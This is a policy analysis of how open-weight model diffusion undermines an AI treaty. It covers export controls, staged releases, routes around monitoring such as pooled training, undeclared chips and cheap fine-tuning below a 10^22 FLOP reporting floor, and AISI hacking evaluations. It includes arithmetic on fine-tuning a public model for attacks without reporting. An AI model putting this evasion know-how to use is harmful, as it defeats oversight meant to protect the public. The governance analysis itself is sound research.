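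After publication, the next place to act is the hosting site. Most people get weights from a few platforms such as Hugging Face, which can take down a model, check who downloads it and remove altered copies. But Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and people who upload modified versions often drop the original restrictions on use, as Tse and colleagues point out. Changing the format of the weights defeats a simple check for identical files. People can also share even the largest models directly with one another. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits per second.

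Cloud providers can check their customers' identities, refuse to host banned models and cut off abusers. This matters because most small groups have to rent hardware for the largest models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often the best placed to act. That seems right for models offered as a service, but it is less convincing when a customer rents a bare server, because the provider may not know what is running on it. A group with its own eight-chip server doesn't need a provider.

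Chip sellers can limit who trains large models and, to some extent, who runs them. They can do nothing about chips already sold, or about small models that run on ordinary graphics cards. Smugglers can also evade their limits. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the MIRI draft's price per chip, that would buy about 5,000 H100s, enough to match the computing used to train Kimi K2.5 in roughly a month.

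Publishers want the business of large users such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, so governments can influence publishers through these users. A government can ban a model from public contracts, or make companies liable for harm caused by modified models in their products. A publisher that hopes to sell services to American or European companies would then have a reason to submit its models for testing. These measures won't deter a criminal who downloads the weights.

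Rules for hosting sites, cloud providers and large users mostly affect people who obey the law. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks such rules are still worthwhile, because a ban that reached Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where few ordinary users would follow. He compares the ban to gun control, which he believes saves lives even though some people evade it. The comparison works for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, but less well for a biological weapon, since a single group with one copy of a model might be enough to make one.

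### Why governments want open models

Resolution 1540 passed unanimously partly because no government openly wants terrorists to have nuclear weapons. Governments have no such shared opposition to the spread of open-weight models, and several promote it.

China has the clearest reasons to let its developers release open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which cheap open models attract users around the world, and those users' improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

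Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see open release mainly as a way to compensate for China's shortage of chips. They quote DeepSeek's founder as telling investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. (Epoch AI's data imply about 14%.) Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware for leading models, and let the government, banks and the military run models offline, where no foreign company can cut them off. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt the models will naturally accept Chinese technical standards too.

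Companies have their own commercial reasons to publish weights. A product director at Z.ai said that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning they won't send their data to a Chinese company's service, so publishing the weights was the only way into that market.

Many American officials and companies want open models too. Just Security published an article arguing that restricting American open models would mostly shift the world toward Chinese ones. MacCarthy reports that Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies lobbied successfully to defend open models after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones.

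Poorer countries perhaps have the strongest case. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the chips that large models need. Most governments elsewhere cannot train a strong model, but they can adapt a published one. Singapore's national AI program and the city of Rio de Janeiro have built models on Qwen.

The spread of these models is therefore partly government policy, and a treaty restricting publication would require governments to give up something they value. A duty of due diligence doesn't help much, since a state is unlikely to try hard to prevent what it is encouraging.

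### Current policy

In late July 2026 APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, encouraged its members to back open-source AI that developers build and release with "strong security assurance". The United States and China both agreed to this wording, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks the phrase gives hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before using them. Both countries now link openness to security, which is useful, but the wording doesn't oblige APEC members to act.

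Two days before that meeting, the United States had threatened sanctions on Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine whether Chinese companies had stolen American technology, chiefly through distillation, a concern that had little to do with safety. He added that the administration supports open-source models (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

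Sanctions for copying models through distillation could slow the development of open-weight models, since copying helps their developers catch up. But the sanctions would not apply to an equally dangerous model that a company had developed without copying.

The strictest American action so far applied to closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawfare called this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 13, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

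American rules have been more lenient toward published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted any model whose weights were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

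On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list and banning exports of 14 of them outright, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft covers models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers who use a model through a Chinese company's service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Companies must register certain exports in advance while the list is pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

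The system has not stopped strong releases so far. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. An account linked to state television said companies could carry on with business "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

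Registration may still matter a good deal for a future treaty. It would create an office that companies have to deal with before they publish, which is roughly what an Article VII clause would require. It would also make it harder for China to claim ignorance of a dangerous release, although the draft is meant to protect Chinese technology, not foreign hospitals.

The European Union has rules that apply directly to publishers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, report serious incidents and keep it secure, even if the weights are open. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous model, but withdrawal has little effect once other people have copies.

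The threshold is also fairly high. Kimi K2.5 was probably trained with a little over half that much computing, so the presumption would not cover it, although the Commission can designate smaller models individually. A company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing to count.

### Between a ban and free release

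The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, whose risks remain acceptable even if its safeguards are removed. The developer restricts or stages the release of a yellow model. It might first let approved researchers examine the model, then sell access through its own service, and publish the weights later or not at all. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Unlike the MIRI draft, the framework leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely.

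Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It gave selected security partners access in August 2026, then opened its service more widely, and finally published the weights, which were available by October 22. This gave defenders at most ten weeks before the weights were public. The delay was useful, but the attacks on Firefox showed that it did not make the published model safe.

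Limiting downloads to approved people is riskier than limiting access to a service, because one dishonest recipient can release the file. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later.

All of this is voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It proposes basing openness on demonstrated safety, with a larger role for public institutes and common standards.

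Some Chinese scholars want the state to decide which models developers may release. At a court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of ordinary open models would only file paperwork, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish models vital to national security. Huang Li would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving toward tiers like these, though they are not law.

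These proposals are close enough to those of Tse and Özcan to give negotiators a starting point. The hardest part would be agreeing on who does the testing. China is unlikely to let American inspectors examine a model it considers a national security asset, and the United States would presumably feel the same about its own.

### Could restriction make things worse?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety if people have no supervised alternative. Those who lose access would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools, or foreign providers that nobody inspects. Governments would see less of what people do with AI, and countries that cannot train their own models would become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Gomes adds that restriction does not address the real weakness, because people can also strip the safeguards from closed models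 wherever a provider sells fine-tuning.

Gomes would build controls into new chips. Secure components in the chips would be able to prove facts about a computation, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the data or the model. The initial rules would require chips to keep a signed record of training runs above a threshold, and to check in regularly with an oversight body or lose some of their capability. They would also allow the most capable models to run only on verified machines that prevent unauthorized copying. An international organization somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system.

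The argument is strongest against restrictions by one country. For example, a Chinese alternative was available for download the day after the June order on Anthropic's models. The argument is much weaker against a rule that the United States and China both enforce, because such a rule would cover most of the strong publishers. MacCarthy, who wants mandatory reviews of open models, also thinks cooperation with China is the way to deal with foreign developers.

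The evidence that restrictions drive people to covert use is weak. Gomes cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade export controls but not that the world would be safer without them. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees wanted help with their work, so the survey is little evidence of what a terrorist would do if the next dangerous model were never published. A hospital that loses an open model may well end up with a worse or less private tool, which is a real problem but a different one from mass harm.

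The second of the three rules is also hard to reconcile with openness. If the most capable models may run only on verified machines that prevent copying, their developers can't publish the weights in any ordinary sense. Gomes defends open weights in general but would in practice keep the most capable models closed, which is close to what Chen and Huang propose. The secure chips also would not help with models that are already public, because people can keep running those on older hardware for years.

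## When diffusion puts a capability beyond a treaty's reach

A treaty reaches a capability if every practical route to that capability passes through something a party state (one that has joined the treaty) can both detect and stop. Routes that would take a private group decades don't count as practical. A state may be able to detect something without being able to stop it, or the reverse. Police who learned that a gang had downloaded a model could seize the gang's computers, but not everyone else's copies of the model. They could easily shut down a hidden cluster of chips if they knew where it was.

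### Five routes around a treaty

People who want a capability can make their own model or use someone else's. If only closed models have the capability, using someone else's means buying access, bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights, and a government can supervise the company that holds them. That control ends once weights with the capability are public, even if the developer trained the model to refuse some requests.

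A public model that falls short of the forbidden capability level may still be a good starting point for reaching it. Anyone who can raise the model to that level with less compute than the monitoring threshold, which is 10^22 FLOP in the MIRI draft, does not have to report the work.

Others may train a model from scratch. Developers who pool their computing power over a network can get around the treaty if they can exceed the training cap without depending on a shared coordinator, such as a company or server, that any party state can reach. A single group can train a model alone once the capability takes no more computing than a few undeclared chips can deliver in a reasonable time.

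All of this can happen inside countries that have signed. The other way a capability can escape the treaty is through a capable state that stays outside it. A member that cheats in secret poses a similar problem, although inspectors have some rights in member countries. Under the MIRI draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to twenty times a year. But the United States and China must both approve each demand, so as the draft is worded, either could block an inspection of its own territory.

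These routes open in a partly predictable order. Let S be the computing needed to train the capability from scratch, and P the computing needed to raise the best public model to it. P can't be larger than S, because anyone can ignore the public model and train from scratch. Better training methods lower both S and P, while a stronger public model lowers only P, which falls to zero once a public model has the capability. A group with a fixed number of chips will therefore be able to upgrade a public model no later than it can train its own, and possibly years earlier. Inspectors who estimate only S will be warned too late.

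### Signposts

James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, then choose signposts, which are measurable developments that show whether each assumption still holds.

The table below gives a signpost for each route and uses the limits in the MIRI draft.

| Route | Signpost | Latest reading | The treaty fails when | Who publishes it |
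|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Best open-weight model's score on the dangerous skill, without safeguards | Hacking: level with the closed frontier of June 2026. Biology: no comparable series | The score reaches the forbidden level | AISI for hacking, nobody for biology |
| Cheap upgrading | FLOP needed to raise the best public model to the forbidden level | None | It is below 10^22 (the legal floor) or about 2 × 10^23 (what 16 H100s can do in a year) | Nobody |
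| Pooled training | Largest finished pooled run, and the services it relied on | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, with several central services | A run passes 10^24 with no service that a member can shut down | Epoch AI for size, nobody regularly for the services |
| Unwatched chips | FLOP needed from scratch, divided by what 16 H100s can do in a year | About 500 for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP, probably falling 3- to 10-fold a year | The ratio reaches 1 | Epoch AI for the rate of fall, nobody for the cost of a particular dangerous ability |
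| Outside state | AI chips in capable non-member states | About 18% of AI computing since 2022 went to countries other than the US and China | A non-member can finish a forbidden run before members can stop it | Epoch AI, by country |

Two of these findings look fairly reassuring. Private groups are still years away from training a frontier model on unmonitored chips, and the largest pooled training run depended on companies that a government could have shut down. Epoch AI nonetheless concludes that pooled projects set a minimum size for the models that regulation can affect, at least where regulators rely on finding data centers. A government can't enforce a cap below what such a network can do.

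Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, across Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. If 18% of those are outside the United States and China, that is about 2.8 million. A country with 100,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilization. Many of the 2.8 million are presumably in allied countries that would join a treaty, so the useful number is how many are in countries that would not.

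Governments cannot recall model weights once they are public, so a warning triggered when an open-weight model reaches the forbidden level comes too late. The warning has to come when a closed model first reaches that level. Governments then have only the lag before a comparable open-weight release, recently three to ten months, in which to act.

Governments have more room to adjust limits on chips. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the computing limits or the definition of a cluster immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. The technical body would also test models from approved medium-sized runs. Scher and colleagues want to use those tests to track how quickly training methods are improving, which would help with the missing figure for unwatched chips.

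### The missing measurement

The most worrying gap in the table is the amount of compute needed to raise public weights to a dangerous level. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes the model as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". The weights of Kimi K3 were already public, so anyone with the same compute and skill could have made something similar. If the upgrade took 10^25 FLOP, only a large company could have done it, and inspectors would probably have noticed, but if it took 10^22 FLOP, a group with sixteen chips could have done it unobserved. There seems to be no public estimate of which figure is closer.

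Even Moonshot's figure might overstate what a skilled attacker would need. The company trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task and held back its hacking ability, while a criminal group would care about only one kind of task.

A group could train Kimi K3 on roughly 120 full simulated attacks on a company network, or 4,800 short hacking tasks, without reporting anything, because the monitoring floor is 10^22 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, a model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to produce a token and another 6 to learn from it. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 8.3 × 10^11 FLOP, and 10^22 FLOP is enough for 12 billion tokens. The estimate assumes that each attempt uses the most tokens AISI allows, which is 100 million for a full attack and 2.5 million for a short task.

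Two of the eight-chip servers that can run QuantTrio's compressed Kimi K3 would together generate about 1,600 tokens a second, so producing 12 billion tokens would take nearly three months. It would take less time if much of each attempt consisted of text that the model only had to read. Nobody outside the companies knows whether this much practice would make the model much better at hacking.

A public institute could give a good team 10^22 FLOP to improve each leading open-weight model, then publish how far the model's score rose while keeping the method secret. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had a similar aim, but the company was testing its own model before a release it wanted to make.

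### Which treaty aims survive

Whether an open route defeats a treaty depends on what the treaty is for. In this table, the capability is the one the treaty is meant to control, so "cheap upgrading" in the second row means upgrading public weights to superintelligence.

| Aim | Public weights | Cheap upgrading | Pooled training | Unwatched chips | Outside state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse at a fixed level of ability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails if the state shares or publishes the model |
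| Halt superintelligence | Survives, since public models are far below it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keep two rival states stable | Survives | Weakened | Mostly survives | Weakened | Weakened as the state catches up |
| Maintain an incident channel | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A treaty against misuse is the most fragile kind because a single published file can defeat it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once good models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse for weapons of mass destruction or check what they are being used for, so a system based on nuclear verification is no longer sufficient. That seems right about monitoring the models themselves. Governments can still watch laboratories and DNA suppliers, but an AI treaty adds nothing to those controls.

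A treaty to halt superintelligence can work even if millions of copies of today's models are in circulation. It fails if someone could turn those copies into superintelligence with little computing power, or could train one from scattered or undeclared chips. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so negotiators can't calculate when the treaty would fail. They can only set the limits low and hope the margin is enough, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues did.

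The United States and China might instead want only to be confident that neither is about to gain a decisive military advantage. A criminal group with a copy of last year's model doesn't affect this. Each government mainly has to watch the other's large data centers. If stability depends partly on each side being able to sabotage the other's biggest projects, it lasts as long as those projects need big sites. Stability becomes fragile when a decisive capability takes so little computing that either government could build it in secret, and it weakens if a third state catches up with both.

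The incident channel that the two governments have agreed on is the most durable arrangement, since it requires only that they keep talking. It could become more valuable as models spread, because both countries would face the same criminals.

### One hacking ability, April to December 2026

"The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, is a good test of these ideas because testers recorded when each kind of model could first complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, and no model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. But it could not complete a second simulated attack on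 a network built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems.

If a treaty had already banned private access to any model that could finish this attack, it could have worked on April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic held the weights and gave access only to selected defenders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump in capability that month, but there were still only two companies to supervise, both in the United States.

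In July, public weights made it possible to get around this treaty. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27, which is 111 days after Mythos Preview was announced. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish one success from three, but Kimi K3's average of 17 steps suggests that it was a weaker attacker.

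When the treaty failed therefore depends on its wording. If it forbade any ability to finish the attack, it failed in late July. If it forbade ability equal to Mythos Preview's, it failed between October, when GLM-5.3's weights became public, and early November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's did. The difference is about three months, as long as some estimates of the whole release lag. Negotiators would have to write the test and the pass mark into the treaty, or they would end up arguing about them while the lag ran out.

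Between July and November, cheaply upgrading an open-weight model may have become another way around the treaty. Moonshot later showed that Kimi K3's public weights could be upgraded into a model much better at hacking, but this did not establish whether a small group could have done the same.

Pooled networks and hidden clusters played no part in this, because companies were giving the models away. States outside a US-China treaty didn't matter either, since Chinese companies made all three of the open-weight models. The two governments could probably have kept this ability from the public for longer by agreeing to hold back a few releases. The MIRI draft's caps on training might have stopped Moonshot and Z.ai from making some of these models. But the draft has no rule against publishing weights, so the companies could still have published any models they had already finished.

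By December it was too late to control this ability, but closed models already had a stronger one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, a treaty could still control this stronger ability until about the middle of 2027, when anyone would be able to download a model that has it.

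### The case for acting early

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act before they are sure of the danger, because stopping AI training too late would be harder to reverse than stopping it too early. Governments that stop too early lose some years of benefits but can lift the limits later. If they wait too long, they can't recall weights or make researchers forget a method, and they may not find chips that have already scattered. Scher and colleagues write that large secret facilities run by states probably don't exist yet, but that governments may start to build them as they realize what is at stake. They also warn that checking how people use AI chips will get harder as models improve, and may become impossible.

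In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated how long others would need to catch up with the leaders under a narrower halt. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues leave open how long those who caught up would then need to reach superintelligence.

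The estimate of a couple of years could be too long if strong weights are public when the halt begins. A company in France or South Korea could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro and use its computing power to improve it, instead of repeating the work of American and Chinese developers.

The same fact is a reason to hurry, since every month of delay gives outsiders a better starting point. But an early halt would require governments to give up useful models to prevent a danger when nobody can tell how far off it is, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this did not exist in 2025. The argument for an early halt is also much stronger for superintelligence than for hacking abilities that anyone can already download.

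### The case for using the lag to build defenses

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a different conclusion about misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She suggests that society use "adaptation buffers" to become harder to hurt. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner* define these as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability.

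This approach accounts for the falling cost of training. As training gets cheaper, governments that wanted to keep a capability out of private hands would eventually have to monitor home computers, whereas a repaired software flaw stays repaired no matter who has the model. Toner therefore considers buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

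The history of nuclear nonproliferation gives some support to this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nonproliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Restricting AI chips, the closest equivalent, is a decent way to limit the training of large models but a poor way to limit the running of models that already exist.

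Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They distinguish measures that change what AI can do from measures that help society avoid, defend against or recover from a harmful use. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on capability, so their argument is compatible with a treaty.

Buffers work only if defenders need less time than the lag gives them. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send out the update within weeks, but a hospital may keep an old machine running for ten years. Defenses against a new pathogen, such as vaccines and better ventilation, could also take years, and nobody has measured the release lag for biology.

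Scher and colleagues argue against relying on adaptation because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may make attack cheap and defense practically impossible. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might with software, attackers may have better tools for a while. Superintelligence could also create kinds of weapons that nobody has thought to defend against.

The two approaches can be combined. A rule that delays publication lengthens the buffer, and defenses built during that time limit the damage when the rule eventually fails. The disagreement is much harder to resolve for superintelligence, because it's unclear what society would do with the extra months.

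### Can one project outside the treaty defeat it?

A treaty that leaves out even one capable state could fail completely. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts most of this objection in an essay. A single careless project outside the agreement would cancel the benefit of every member's caution if it went past the limit members had agreed to. Partial membership might even increase the danger, since the most responsible developers would slow down while the most reckless kept going.

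Outsiders can also weaken a treaty without building superintelligence. The cost of monitoring them makes joining less attractive, especially for small countries. A dishonest member can move its forbidden research to a country that inspectors can't enter. Even a few leading researchers who emigrate can take much of the scarce expertise with them. Companies outside the treaty don't bear the costs of compliance, so companies inside will lobby their governments to leave. And if members suspect that an outsider is close to building superintelligence and can't be stopped, they may abandon the treaty and try to build it first.

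The team still thinks a partial treaty can work if its members control the supply of chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would include almost everyone who can make advanced chips. It could refuse to sell them to outsiders, whose existing chips would eventually wear out. It would also monitor what people did with rented chips in member countries. Citizens of those countries could not legally help a forbidden project anywhere. Members would get access to shared computing and help with costs, while outsiders would face trade restrictions. A project that came close to superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

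The essay's examples are less reassuring than its plan. It offers North Korea and Iran as models for dealing with countries that pursue forbidden technology, but heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them outside the nuclear treaty. Most people consider that treaty a success because so few countries did, but four failures would be too many for a treaty meant to prevent even one superintelligence.

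However, the team believes that an outside state with few chips would need many years of research to make up for its lack of computing power. That is plausible if the state has to start from scratch, but less so if treaty members keep publishing strong models for it to build on. The MIRI draft forbids members to publish banned research, but it has no such rule for model weights. A treaty has a greater need for that rule when some states have not joined.

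The main misuse risk from a state outside the treaty is that it will release a dangerous model. If it does, anyone in the member countries can download the model the same day, and chip controls won't stop them. A partial treaty can still help, because if members hold back their own models and the best outside developer is a year behind, defenders get an extra year to prepare.

### Evidence that would separate these views

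The most informative test would probably measure how far a skilled team can improve public models with 10^22 FLOP. If such a team could regularly match the next generation of closed models, controls on training would do little to prevent misuse once a nearly dangerous model was public. That result would favor Toner's approach to misuse and make Scher and colleagues' warnings about delay more urgent. If the team made little progress, governments would have more time than either side fears.

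Governments could also measure how fast defenders act. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in important software, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the update. Governments could therefore track the share of affected hospitals, utilities and companies that had installed the updates by the time open-weight models caught up. A high share would support treating the lag as a buffer, while a rise in successful attacks after each release of a strong open-weight model would support controls on publication.

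The dispute over partial membership depends on how well other countries could do by themselves. France's Mistral and similar developers can currently learn from American and Chinese models, so their present position is weak evidence of how they would fare without them. Better evidence would be the best model that a company outside the United States and China had trained from scratch, without distillation or anyone else's weights. If such models are two or three years behind, a treaty between the two countries would gain roughly that much time. If they are only six months behind, it would gain little more than MIRI expects from an American pause alone.
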